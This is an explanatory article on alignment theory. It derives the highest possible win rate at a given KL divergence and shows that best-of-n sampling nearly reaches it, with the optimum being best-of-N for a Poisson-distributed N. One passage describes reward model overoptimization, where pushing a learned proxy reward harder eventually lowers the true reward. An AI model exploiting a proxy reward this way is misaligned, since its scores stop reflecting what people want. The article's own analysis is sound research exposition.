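# How close best-of-n sampling comes to the best possible win rate for a given KL divergence

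## What are best-of-n, win rate and KL divergence?

Best-of-n sampling improves a language model's answers without retraining it. The model answers the same prompt n times, a reward function scores the answers, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. KL divergence measures how far a method's answers drift from the original model's, and win rate is how often they beat the original model's. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, compared best-of-n with the highest win rate any method could reach at the same KL divergence. Best-of-n falls short of that maximum by less than one percentage point at n = 2, and by even less as n grows. So if their assumptions hold, no training method has much room to do better on these two measures.

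### One prompt with three answers

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer and samples one from that distribution. A *policy* is any rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over answers. The *base model* is the policy before alignment, the process of steering it towards answers people prefer. Many papers call it the reference policy, and it has usually already had some training on example answers. A *reward function* takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, higher for better answers.

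Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and suppose the base model only ever gives three answers to it.

| Answer | Reward | Probability under the base model | Probability under best-of-2 | Density ratio | Chance of beating a base answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney." | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| "Canberra." | 2 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 1.3 | 0.65 |
| "Canberra, though many people guess Sydney." | 3 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 1.8 | 0.90 |

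Best-of-2 draws two answers independently and returns the better one. It returns "Sydney." only when both draws are "Sydney.", which happens with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The probability that neither draw is the long answer is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Subtracting the 0.25 for two draws of "Sydney." leaves 0.39 for "Canberra." The long answer gets the other 0.36. A larger n shifts the probabilities further, and best-of-10 returns the wrong answer about once in a thousand tries.

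The *win rate* of a policy is the probability that one of its answers has a higher reward than an independent answer from the base model, with a tie counting one half. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, define it this way. In the example "Sydney." beats nothing and ties with half of the base model's answers, so its chance is 0.25. "Canberra." beats the 0.5 that are "Sydney." and ties with 0.3, which makes 0.65. The long answer beats 0.8 and ties with 0.2, which makes 0.90. Averaging over the answers that best-of-2 returns gives

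0.25 × 0.25 + 0.39 × 0.65 + 0.36 × 0.90 = 0.64.

The base model's win rate against itself is always 50 percent, so best-of-2 has raised the win rate from 50 to 64 percent. This calculation used only the order of the rewards, not their sizes. It is often convenient to replace an answer's reward with its *reward quantile*, the share of the base model's answers that score no higher. Here the quantiles are 0.5, 0.8 and 1. When rewards have no ties, an answer's chance of winning equals its quantile.

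KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) starts from the *density ratio*, which is how many times likelier an answer is under the policy than under the base model. Take the natural logarithm of that ratio and average it over the policy's answers:

0.25 × ln 0.5 + 0.39 × ln 1.3 + 0.36 × ln 1.8 ≈ −0.173 + 0.102 + 0.212 = 0.141.

KL divergence is measured in *nats* here because it is computed with the natural logarithm. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For comparison, a policy that always gave the long answer would have a win rate of 90 percent and a KL divergence of ln 5, about 1.61 nats. Researchers average both quantities over a set of prompts. They cannot list every answer a real model could give, so outside of toy examples they mostly estimate the quantities from samples or use formulas.

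### Why drift is on the other axis

Always returning the highest-scoring text the model can produce would easily give a high win rate, but a reward measures only part of what people want from a model. A developer who rewards politeness still wants correct arithmetic. Gui and colleagues describe the goal as improving a target attribute, such as helpfulness, while changing other attributes, such as reasoning ability, as little as possible. Nobody can list and test all those other attributes, so researchers use KL divergence as a stand-in. A policy that gives nearly the same distribution of answers as the base model has presumably kept nearly the same abilities, which is the reason Beirami and colleagues give for wanting a small divergence.

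Another, more practical worry is that the reward model, the neural network that supplies the scores in most real systems, learned from a limited range of answers. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, penalized KL divergence partly to stop their policy from producing text too unlike the answers the reward model was trained on. Even so, KL divergence is not an exact measure of harm. Gui and colleagues found large changes in answer length that their KL estimates barely reflected.

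Researchers usually plot KL divergence on the horizontal axis and win rate, or average reward, on the vertical axis. Each policy is a point on this plot, and varying a method's parameter, such as n in best-of-n, traces a curve. The *frontier* is the curve of the highest win rate that any policy can reach at each KL divergence.

A policy can diverge from the original model without gaining much win rate. For example, a policy that gives the three answers about Australia with probabilities 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10 has a KL divergence of 0.139 nats, almost the same as best-of-2's 0.141. Yet its win rate is only 53.5 percent, because it moved probability away from the best answer as well as from the worst. Best-of-2 has a win rate of 64.0 percent, close to the highest possible on this prompt at 0.141 nats, which is about 64.2 percent.

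### How training pursues the same trade-off

Most alignment training looks for a policy π that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer drawn from π, r is the reward, E denotes the average, and π₀ is the base model. The developer chooses the positive number β. A large β keeps the policy close to the base model, and a small one lets it chase reward. This is the *KL-regularized objective*, and it has an exact solution:

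π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. A distribution of this form is an *exponential tilt* of the base model. With β = 2, the three answers about Australia get 22.6, 36.9 and 40.5 percent. For a real model Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write, which is far too expensive to compute, so developers approach the solution by training.

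The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually with proximal policy optimization (PPO). People first compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from their choices. The standard Bradley–Terry assumption is that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' rewards and σ is the logistic function. An answer whose reward is one point higher therefore has a 73 percent chance of being preferred. Then the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program subtracts β times the logarithm of the density ratio from each score, which on average equals the KL penalty in the objective. PPO changes the language model's weights slightly to make answers with high adjusted scores more likely, and the cycle repeats. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019),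 Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues noticed that runs with the same β could end at quite different KL divergences, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen value. The process takes a lot of computation, and Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days for a model with 6.7 billion parameters.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the exact solution around and solved it for the reward:

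r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Two answers to the same prompt share the same Z(x), so it cancels from the difference between their rewards, and the Bradley–Terry formula needs only that difference. The result is a loss that one can compute directly from the language model's own probabilities. For a pair in which people preferred answer w to answer l, it is

−log σ(β log ρ_w − β log ρ_l),

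where ρ_w and ρ_l are the density ratios of the two answers. Training starts with both ratios at 1 and lowers the loss by raising ρ_w relative to ρ_l. Pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round have the most influence on each update. The whole procedure runs on a fixed collection of comparisons, and the model never has to generate text while it trains. If the Bradley–Terry assumption is correct, DPO and PPO-based RLHF aim at the same exponential tilt.

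Best-of-n does not change the base model's weights, so there is no β to tune and no divergence to estimate during training. The base model itself writes every answer that best-of-n returns, and the drift comes entirely from the selection. When preferences change, one has to update only the reward model, as *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out, whereas PPO or DPO would require retraining the language model. However, the base model must generate n answers for each prompt rather than one, for as long as the system is in use. Even so, *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) describes best-of-n as a strong baseline that performs remarkably well at small n.

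### Which reward, and why win rate

The discussion so far took the reward as given, but experiments often involve two. The *proxy reward* is the learned score that a method optimizes, and the *gold reward* is the score that the experimenters treat as the truth. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted to measure how the two diverge, but collecting enough human judgments was too expensive. They instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. Its scores were the gold reward, and its choices between pairs of answers served as training data for proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. As they optimized a proxy harder, the gold reward rose at first and then fell. Optimizing a proxy so hard that the gold reward falls is called *overoptimization*. The result on best-of-n applies to the reward used to rank the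 samples, so a policy can be almost on the frontier for a proxy and well below it for the gold reward.

Win rate is used instead of average reward because people's choices reveal the order of their preferences, not a numerical scale. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people struggled to score answers consistently, so the researchers asked them to pick the best of several. Suppose people prefer the long answer to "Canberra." and "Canberra." to "Sydney." Rewards of 0 for "Sydney.", 2 for "Canberra." and 3 for the long answer fit those choices, but so does raising the last reward to 30. A change of scale that keeps the order is called a *monotone transformation*, and it can change which policy has the higher average reward. A policy that always answers "Canberra." averages 2 on both scales. One that chooses between "Sydney." and the long answer by coin toss averages 1.5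 on the first scale and 15 on the second, so the ranking of the two policies reverses although nobody's preferences have changed. Their win rates stay at 65 and 57.5 percent, respectively.

Gui and colleagues measure success by win rate for this reason. Stretching the rewards doesn't affect best-of-n either, since it picks the same answer on either scale. But it does change the exponential tilt. With β still at 2, the long answer would go from 40.5 percent of replies to almost all of them.

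This argument is weaker for someone who trusts the Bradley–Terry formula, which lets us calculate the gap in reward between two answers from how often people prefer one to the other. A gap of 1 produces a 73 percent majority, while a gap of 28 produces near unanimity, so enough comparisons would tell the two scales apart. The formula leaves undetermined only a constant added to all the rewards for a prompt, and Rafailov and colleagues show that this constant has no effect on the optimal policy. Preferences therefore leave the scale undetermined if we know only which answer people prefer, not how often, or if we doubt the formula. Gui and colleagues say it is unclear when the formula holds. They also accept that win rate is the wrong measure where rewards have a real scale, because it counts a narrow win the same as an enormous one.

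### How best-of-n came into use

Language model researchers plotted reward against KL divergence before best-of-n became a common method in their field. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues trained a small model to continue passages from books in a cheerful tone, using a classifier of product reviews as the reward. Because they knew this reward exactly, they could estimate the best possible reward at each KL divergence and plot it next to their PPO results.

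A year later, Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n as a testing tool. To find out how far they could optimize different measures of summary quality before human readers stopped agreeing with them, they selected the best of up to 2,048 summaries according to each measure. They called the technique inefficient but liked that it was simple and unaffected by monotone transformations of the measure. A footnote gave its KL divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, a formula that later papers used widely. The formula is accurate only when the model almost never repeats an answer; for the Australian example it gives 0.193 rather than 0.141. They also noted that, at equal average reward, their PPO policies were further from the starting model than best-of-n was.

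*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) made best-of-n part of the finished system, where earlier work had left it in an appendix. The team trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions by browsing the web, then sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. People preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to its single answers 68 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning against the same kind of reward model reached 58 percent, and it added so little on top of best-of-n that the team left it out of their main evaluations. If the reward model had judged the comparisons, best-of-64 would have won about 98 percent of them, because a single answer outscores 64 others only once in 65 tries. The gap between 98 and 68 percent reflects both errors in the reward model and disagreement among people, and we can't tell from the 68 percent figure how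 much each contributes.

The next year, OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gave KL divergence, the quantity on the horizontal axis, a second interpretation as a measure of how much optimization a method has done. It treated best-of-n as a convenient subject because the mathematics is simple. Gao and colleagues used the same measure in their experiments, taking best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) continues this approach, citing their curves as its closest precedent and examining how the preference data behind a proxy should limit the drift.

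## What is the highest win rate possible at a given KL divergence?

A policy with a KL divergence of 0.25 nats from the base model can win at most about 70 percent of comparisons against it, and a policy at 2 nats can win at most about 95 percent. These limits are the same for every language model, prompt and reward function if rewards have no ties. Gui and colleagues derive them in the first theorem of their paper, using little more than the definition of KL divergence.

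### From rewards to quantiles

We consider a single prompt and assume that no two answers share a reward and no single answer has a noticeable probability. We write u for an answer's reward quantile, which is the probability that a sample from the base model has a lower reward. A sample from the base model has a 10 percent chance of having u below 0.1, and the chance of falling below any other cut-off between 0 and 1 likewise equals the cut-off, so u is uniform on 0 to 1 under the base model. This holds whether the rewards run from −3 to 5 or bunch up around two values.

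An answer with quantile u beats a fraction u of the base model's answers, so a policy's win rate is the average of u over the answers it gives. We call the density of quantiles among those answers g(u). For the base model, g is 1 everywhere and the win rate is one half. Suppose a policy returns only answers from the top half, in the same relative proportions as the base model. Then g is 2 above the median and 0 below it. The average quantile is 0.75, so the win rate is 75 percent. Since g is 2 for every answer the policy gives, its KL divergence from the base model is ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

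KL divergence also depends on how a policy chooses among answers of similar quality, which has no effect on the win rate. To see this, divide the answers into narrow bands by quantile. The chain rule for KL divergence splits a policy's drift into two parts:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = KL between the distributions over bands + average KL within the bands.

If the bands are narrow enough, only the first part can change the win rate. Suppose half of the answers in every band use British spelling and half use American, and a policy drops the American ones but otherwise keeps the base model's proportions. The density ratio is again 2 for every answer the policy gives, so its KL divergence from the base model is also 0.69 nats, but its win rate is still 50 percent.

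A policy on the frontier has no drift of the second kind, so its density ratio depends on u alone. The ratio is then g(u), and the KL divergence is the integral of g(u) log g(u) from 0 to 1. We can therefore choose among curves g on that interval instead of among all distributions over texts.

### The best use of a KL budget

What remains is to find the density g with the highest average u when its KL divergence has a fixed value D. Gui and colleagues show that for some β this is the same as maximizing the KL-regularized objective with the quantile in place of the reward, so the solution is an exponential tilt by u. With c = 1/β, it is

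g_c(u) = exp(cu)/Z = c · exp(cu)/(exp(c) − 1),

where Z, the integral of exp(cu) from 0 to 1, equals (exp(c) − 1)/c. Because the tilt uses quantiles, stretching the rewards leaves it unchanged.

The proof that nothing does better is short, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) writes it out for an arbitrary reward. Take any density g. Since log g_c(u) = cu − log Z, its divergence from the tilt is

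KL(g ‖ g_c) = KL(g ‖ uniform) − c · (average u under g) + log Z.

Rearranging gives

average u under g = [KL(g ‖ uniform) + log Z − KL(g ‖ g_c)] / c.

If we choose c so that the tilt has KL divergence D, the first two terms in the brackets are the same for the tilt and any other policy with that divergence. The last term is zero for the tilt and positive for any other policy, so the tilt wins more often. The other policy's win rate is lower by its KL divergence from the tilt divided by c. For example, keeping the top half of the answers gives a win rate of 75 percent at 0.69 nats. The tilt with the same divergence has c = 5.26, and the policy's KL divergence from that tilt is 0.34 nats. The shortfall is therefore 0.34/5.26, or about 6.5 percentage points, which makes the highest possible win rate at 0.69 nats 81.5 percent.

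The win rate and KL divergence of the tilt follow from Z. The average of u under g_c is the derivative of log Z with respect to c, and the KL divergence is c times that average minus log Z, as Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, work out step by step. The results are

W(c) = 1/(1 − exp(−c)) − 1/c,

D(c) = c · W(c) − log((exp(c) − 1)/c).

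Each positive c gives one point on the frontier. There is no simple formula for W in terms of D, so to find the highest win rate at a particular KL divergence, we have to solve the second equation for c numerically and substitute it into the first.

| Highest win rate | KL divergence (nats) | c | Density ratio of the best answers | Density ratio of the worst answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
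| 60% | 0.06 | 1.23 | 1.74 | 0.51 |
| 70% | 0.25 | 2.67 | 2.87 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 4.80 | 4.84 | 0.04 |
| 90% | 1.30 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.0005 |
| 95% | 2.00 | 20 | 20 | 0.00000004 |
| 99% | 3.61 | 100 | 100 | practically 0 |

At a win rate of 70 percent, the optimal policy gives the best answers almost three times as often as the base model does, and the worst answers a fifth as often. It never rules out an answer completely, but at win rates of about 90 percent and above, it almost never gives the worst ones.

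### Why early gains are cheap and later ones dear

Raising the win rate from 50 to 60 percent takes 0.06 nats, while raising it from 80 to 90 percent takes 0.69, more than ten times as much. Differentiating the two formulas shows that a small increase in c raises D by c times as much as it raises W, so the slope of the frontier is 1/c. That slope is 81 percentage points per nat at a win rate of 60 percent, 10 at 90 percent, and 1 at 99 percent.

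Near the base model, drift costs almost nothing. Suppose a policy makes the better answers slightly likelier, by a fraction of about ε, and the worse ones slightly less likely. Its win rate rises in proportion to ε. The logarithms of the density ratios are also of size ε, but they are positive for some answers and negative for others, and because the probabilities must still add up to one they almost cancel in the average. What is left is of size ε². For the optimal tilt with small c, W is about 1/2 + c/12 and D is about c²/24, and eliminating c gives

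W ≈ 1/2 + √(D/6).

Doubling a small gain in win rate therefore requires four times as much KL divergence. A win rate of 55 percent requires 0.015 nats, and 60 percent requires 0.061. The approximation is still close at higher win rates, giving 70.5 percent where the true limit is 70. It always overestimates the limit, so no policy can have a win rate above 1/2 + √(D/6) at any D.

Researchers had noticed similar square-root growth for average reward before anyone had an exact formula. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) cites those observations and a proof by Mroueh and Nitsure that the square root is an upper bound, then replaces that bound with an equality. The gain in average reward from the optimal tilt is β times the sum of the KL divergences between the base model and the tilt in both directions. The paper works with raw rewards, but the identity also applies to quantiles.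 At a win rate of 80 percent, the two divergences are 0.617 and 0.823 nats and β is 1/4.80, so the gain is 1.44/4.80 = 0.30, which matches the increase from 50 to 80 percent.

For large c, on the other hand, W is about 1 − 1/c and D is about log c − 1, so

1 − W ≈ exp(−(D + 1)).

The left side is the share of comparisons that the policy loses. Halving it takes another ln 2 (about 0.69) nats of KL divergence, however small it already is, so raising the win rate from 80 to 90 percent takes about as much as raising it from 90 to 95 percent. The approximation is already accurate to within 0.2 percentage points at a win rate of 80 percent, so the two limits together describe nearly the whole curve.

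Each further gain in win rate takes more KL divergence because the policy runs out of bad answers to avoid. At a win rate of 90 percent, its answers already beat 90 percent of the base model's answers on average. To do better, it has to give up some good answers and concentrate on a small group of even better ones. For the top 1 percent of the base model's answers to make up most of the policy's output, their average density ratio must be above 50, and KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the policy's output.

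### Why every prompt gets the same budget

W(c) and D(c) are the same functions for every prompt, because the quantiles are uniform even though the answers and rewards differ. Gui and colleagues prove that this holds for any policy whose density ratio is a fixed function of the quantile, not only for the optimal one.

With raw rewards, the normalizer Z(x) depends on how the rewards for each prompt are spread, and a single β produces a large drift on prompts with widely spread rewards and a small one elsewhere. With quantiles, Z is β(exp(1/β) − 1) for every prompt, so it doesn't need to be estimated. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) uses this exact normalizer to fit the optimal policy by regression on individual answers, whereas DPO needs pairs to cancel Z(x).

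For a given average KL divergence over many prompts, the average win rate is highest when every prompt has the same KL divergence. Suppose two prompts share 1.234 nats. If each gets half, both reach a win rate of 80 percent. If one gets everything, it reaches 89.3 percent while the other stays at 50, and the average is only 69.6. The reason is that the frontier is concave, meaning that its slope falls as D grows. If two prompts have different KL divergences, moving a little from the larger to the smaller therefore gains more wins than it loses. For example, if one prompt is at 80 percent and the other at 90, the first gains about 21 points per nat and the second loses 10.

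The frontier across any set of prompts is therefore the same curve as for one prompt. In Gui and colleagues' proof, this appears as a single constant c shared by every prompt. The argument assumes that wins on all prompts count equally. A developer who cares more about medical questions than about trivia should allow a larger KL divergence on the medical questions.

A recent result suggests that quantiles also make prompts interchangeable for goals other than win rate. In *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) look for the policy that maximizes the expected best reward among k of its own answers, minus a KL penalty. When the reward is the quantile u, their solution multiplies the base model's probabilities by a function of u that depends only on k and β, so it is the same for every prompt. When answers are either right or wrong, so that nearly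 all of them tie, their solution is equivalent to using a penalty whose strength varies with the prompt's difficulty.

### The same reward in IPO

Quantile rewards had already appeared in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024), which was motivated by a different concern, that DPO overfits. If one answer always beats another, the Bradley–Terry formula requires an infinite gap in reward between them, and the optimal policy then gives the losing answer zero probability no matter how large β is. An answer that 80 percent of people prefer can easily win every comparison by chance if the data set contains only three or four of them.

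Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), rewards an answer by the probability that a person prefers it to a random answer from whichever policy produced the comparison data. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) formulates IPO with the base model as that policy. If, in addition, people always choose the answer with the higher reward, the probability is exactly u, and IPO's ideal solution is the frontier policy with c = 1/β. Beirami and colleagues also point out this connection. Since u lies between 0 and 1, the density ratios of two answers can differ by a factor of at most exp(1/β), so the KL penalty always limits how far the policy can move from the base model.

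People disagree, which moves the preference probabilities closer to one half. The probabilities are then no longer uniformly distributed, so the formulas for W and D don't apply. But the argument for the tilt holds for any score, so IPO's ideal solution still has the highest human win rate against the base model that any policy with the same KL divergence can achieve.

### What the derivation takes for granted

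The derivation assumes that rewards are continuous, which real rewards are not, because a model can write only countably many texts. Gui and colleagues consider this assumption mild because so many answers are possible, and Khalaf and colleagues think that assuming uniform rewards loses little generality. The assumption fits essays better than one-word answers. The derivation also treats the reward as known. If u comes from a learned proxy, the frontier limits only the win rate measured by that proxy.

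The other assumption is that any policy is allowed, including ones that no neural network could represent. The upper limit holds without this assumption, since restricting the choice of policies could only lower the best win rate, but the limit may then be unreachable. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so following the tilt would require calculating, after each token, the average of exp(cu) over every possible way of finishing the answer. Khalaf and colleagues regard that calculation as prohibitive. Knowing Z does not help, because Z gives the average only at the start of the answer.

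In principle, rejection sampling gets around this using only complete answers. It draws an answer from the base model, keeps it with probability exp(−c(1 − u)), and otherwise discards it and draws again. The kept answers follow the optimal tilt exactly. The average number of draws equals the density ratio of the best answers, so a win rate of 80 percent takes 4.84 draws on average and one of 90 percent takes 10. However, this procedure requires the exact quantile u of every draw, and estimating a quantile takes many more samples from the base model, whereas best-of-n only has to rank its n answers.

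## How close does best-of-n come to this limit?

Best-of-2 wins 66.7 percent of comparisons with the base model, and no policy with the same KL divergence can win more than 67.6 percent. Best-of-8 wins 88.89 percent, and the limit at its KL divergence is 88.97 percent. All these figures assume continuous rewards. They follow from short formulas for the win rate and KL divergence of best-of-n.

### Best-of-n in terms of quantiles

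Under the base model the reward quantile u is uniform on 0 to 1, so best-of-n returns the highest of n independent uniform numbers. The highest number lies below a value u only if all n do, which happens with probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of quantiles among the returned answers:

g_n(u) = n · u^(n−1).

With n = 4, for example, the very best answers are four times as likely as under the base model, and an answer of median quality is half as likely. Best-of-4 returns an answer from the bottom half one time in 16 and one from the top tenth 34 percent of the time.

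The win rate is the average of u under this density, which is n/(n + 1). Beirami and colleagues get the same result without an integral. If we draw n + 1 answers from the base model, give n of them to best-of-n and use the last one as the opponent, each answer is equally likely to be the best. The opponent therefore wins one time in n + 1, and best-of-n wins the other n times.

For the KL divergence we need the average logarithm of the density ratio, which for an answer with quantile u is log n + (n − 1) log u. The returned quantile lies below u with probability uⁿ, so uⁿ is itself uniformly distributed. The logarithm of a uniform number averages −1, hence log u averages −1/n, and

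KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This is the formula from Stiennon and colleagues' footnote, and under continuous rewards it is exact.

For large n the KL divergence is close to log n − 1. Doubling n then adds about 0.69 nats and roughly halves the share of comparisons that best-of-n loses, which is the same exchange rate as on the upper part of the frontier. Beirami and colleagues also eliminate n from the two formulas. The best-of-n curve is

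D = log(W/(1 − W)) + 1/W − 2,

so a win rate of 80 percent corresponds to log 4 + 1.25 − 2 = 0.636 nats.

### The size of the gap

To compare best-of-n with the frontier, we numerically find the c at which D(c) equals best-of-n's KL divergence for each n, then compute W(c). The last column shows how much more KL divergence best-of-n has than the optimal policy with the same win rate.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate of best-of-n | Highest possible win rate | Shortfall (percentage points) | Extra KL at equal win rate (nats) |
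|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 66.67% | 67.59% | 0.92 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 0.432 | 75.00% | 75.64% | 0.64 | 0.023 |
| 4 | 0.636 | 80.00% | 80.40% | 0.40 | 0.019 |
| 8 | 1.204 | 88.89% | 88.97% | 0.08 | 0.007 |
| 16 | 1.835 | 94.12% | 94.13% | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| 64 | 3.175 | 98.46% | 98.46% | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |

Gui and colleagues found that, among whole numbers, the shortfall is largest at n = 2. Allowing fractional values of n in the formula for the best-of-n curve, the largest shortfall is 0.95 percentage points, near n = 1.8.

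Few experiments could detect a gap of that size. Distinguishing a policy with a win rate of 66.7 percent from one with 67.6 percent would take about 40,000 comparisons for each policy, at the usual 5 percent significance level and with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

The gap looks larger as a share of the possible gain, though. Best-of-2 gains 16.7 percentage points over the base model's 50 percent, where 17.6 were possible, so it misses about 5 percent of the available gain. The shortfall drops to 1.3 percent at n = 4 and 0.2 percent at n = 8. Gui and colleagues' phrase "essentially optimal" is therefore a little generous at n = 2 but hard to dispute from n = 8 onwards.

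The large-n formulas show how fast the gap closes. At a win rate of n/(n + 1), the frontier has a KL divergence of about log(n + 1) − 1, and best-of-n has log n − 1 + 1/n. The difference is

1/n − log(1 + 1/n) ≈ 1/(2n²).

For n = 16, this approximation gives 0.0020 nats, and the true value is 0.0019. It fails for very small n because the large-n formula for the frontier is too crude there. At n = 2, it gives 0.125 nats instead of 0.021. The slope of the frontier near best-of-n's KL divergence is about 1/n, so the shortfall in win rate at equal KL divergence is about 1/(2n³). Doubling n cuts this shortfall by a factor of about eight.

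### Why the two curves nearly coincide

Best-of-n and the optimal policy both reweight the base model by a function of the quantile. On a logarithmic scale, their density ratios are

best-of-n: log n + (n − 1) · log u

optimal policy: a constant + c · u.

Best-of-n is thus also an exponential tilt, but it tilts by log u, while the optimum tilts by u. Tilting by u is equivalent to tilting by u − 1, because normalization cancels the constant, and log u is close to u − 1 when u is close to 1. At u = 0.9, log u is −0.105 and u − 1 is −0.1. The gap grows as u falls. The values are −0.69 and −0.5 at u = 0.5, and −2.3 and −0.9 at u = 0.1.

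The gap between best-of-n and the limit depends on how often a policy gives answers from the region where the scores differ. Best-of-8 takes 94 percent of its answers from the top 30 percent of the base model's range, and best-of-64 takes 96 percent from the top 5 percent. The two tilts may differ by a large factor far below these ranges, but both policies rarely give answers from there. Among whole numbers, best-of-2 falls furthest short of the limit because it still takes almost half of its answers from below the 70th percentile.

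At n = 2, the win rate of best-of-n is 0.9 percentage points below that of the optimal policy with the same KL divergence. That optimal policy has c = 2.29.

| Answers from | Base model | Best-of-2 | Optimal policy at 0.193 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom tenth | 10% | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Top tenth | 10% | 19.0% | 22.8% |

Compared with the optimal policy, best-of-2 avoids the worst answers too thoroughly and favors the best ones too little. Avoiding bad answers does raise the win rate, but the KL divergence used to remove the last few would raise it more if used to favor the best answers. The two policies are still close, with a KL divergence of best-of-2 from the optimal policy of 0.021 nats. Dividing this by c = 2.29, as in the proof of the frontier, gives the shortfall of 0.92 percentage points.

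Best-of-n is exactly optimal for a different goal. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that, for continuous rewards, best-of-n achieves the highest expected reward at its KL divergence only if the reward is a constant plus a positive multiple of log u. On that scale, moving an answer from the 1st percentile to the 2nd is worth as much as moving it from the 50th to the 100th, since both double u. When the goal is win rate, the second move is worth fifty times as much as the first. Someone who valued answers on the log scale would therefore be right to avoid low percentiles as strongly as best-of-n does.

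### The optimum is best-of-N with a random N

Plain best-of-n also gives only coarse control over KL divergence, a limitation noted in *ExpBoN* (Liu, Wan and Gündüz, 2026). The divergence is zero at n = 1 and 0.193 nats at n = 2, with no setting in between.

A coin toss fills the hole. For each answer, toss a coin, and use the base model on heads and best-of-2 on tails. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) uses mixtures of this kind, between the base model and best-of-n, to reach arbitrarily small divergences. With a fair coin the density of quantiles is

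½ · 1 + ½ · 2u = ½ + u,

and the win rate is halfway between 50 and 66.7 percent, at 58.3. The KL divergence is only 0.043 nats, less than a quarter of best-of-2's. At that divergence the highest possible win rate is 58.4 percent, so the shortfall is 0.08 percentage points, much smaller than that of best-of-2 itself.

The developer has to toss the coin again for every answer. Using the base model on half of the prompts and best-of-2 on the other half would also give a win rate of 58.3 percent, but the average KL divergence would be 0.097 nats, more than twice as much. Tossing the coin for every answer gives a lower KL divergence because it averages the two methods' density ratios on the same prompt before the logarithm is taken, whereas splitting the prompts averages the two KL divergences.

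If randomizing between two values of n helps this much, what is the best way to randomize over all of them? The exponential series answers the question in a few lines. The density of the optimal policy is

g_c(u) = c · exp(cu)/(exp(c) − 1).

Replace exp(cu) by its series 1 + cu + (cu)²/2! + (cu)³/3! + …, and multiply each term by c. The term containing u^(n−1) becomes cⁿu^(n−1)/(n − 1)!, which equals (cⁿ/n!) · n u^(n−1). Therefore

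g_c(u) = Σ p_n · n u^(n−1), summing over n = 1, 2, 3, …, with p_n = cⁿ / [n! (exp(c) − 1)].

The factor n u^(n−1) is the density of best-of-n, and the weights p_n are the probabilities of a Poisson distribution with mean c, conditioned on the result being at least 1. (The Poisson distribution describes how many events happen in a fixed period when they occur independently at a constant rate.) So the optimal policy is itself best-of-N with a random N. It draws N from the Poisson distribution, redrawing if N is zero, then draws N answers and returns the best.

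To match the KL divergence of best-of-2, we set c = 2.29. The procedure draws one answer 25.8 percent of the time, two 29.6 percent, three 22.5 percent, and four or more 22.1 percent. Its win rate is the average of N/(N + 1), which is 67.6 percent, exactly the limit. Occasionally drawing a single answer lets some bad answers through, and occasionally drawing many adds answers from the very top. Together these correct both faults of best-of-2.

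This procedure requires only a ranking of the sampled answers, while the rejection sampler for the same policy requires their exact quantiles. N must be chosen without looking at the answers, because a rule that stops early after seeing a good answer produces a different distribution.

The identity gives another way to see why a fixed n does so well. A Poisson variable with a large mean c usually falls within about 2√c of c. With c = 100, N is between 80 and 120 about 96 percent of the time. Best-of-80 and best-of-120 have win rates of 98.8 and 99.2 percent, so replacing N with a single number in this range changes little.

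Randomizing takes some extra computation. The average N is c/(1 − exp(−c)), which is 4.84 draws at a win rate of 80 percent, whereas best-of-4 reaches the same win rate with 4. Randomizing lowers the KL divergence from 0.636 to 0.617 nats. Few developers would notice the difference, so the identity is more useful for understanding best-of-n than for replacing it.

### Best-of-Poisson and other approximations

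Khalaf and colleagues developed almost the same procedure in 2025 while looking for a practical substitute for the exponential tilt. Their method, Best-of-Poisson, draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and returns the best of that many answers. Adding one ensures that there is at least one answer to choose from. The exact version ensures this by discarding zeros instead.

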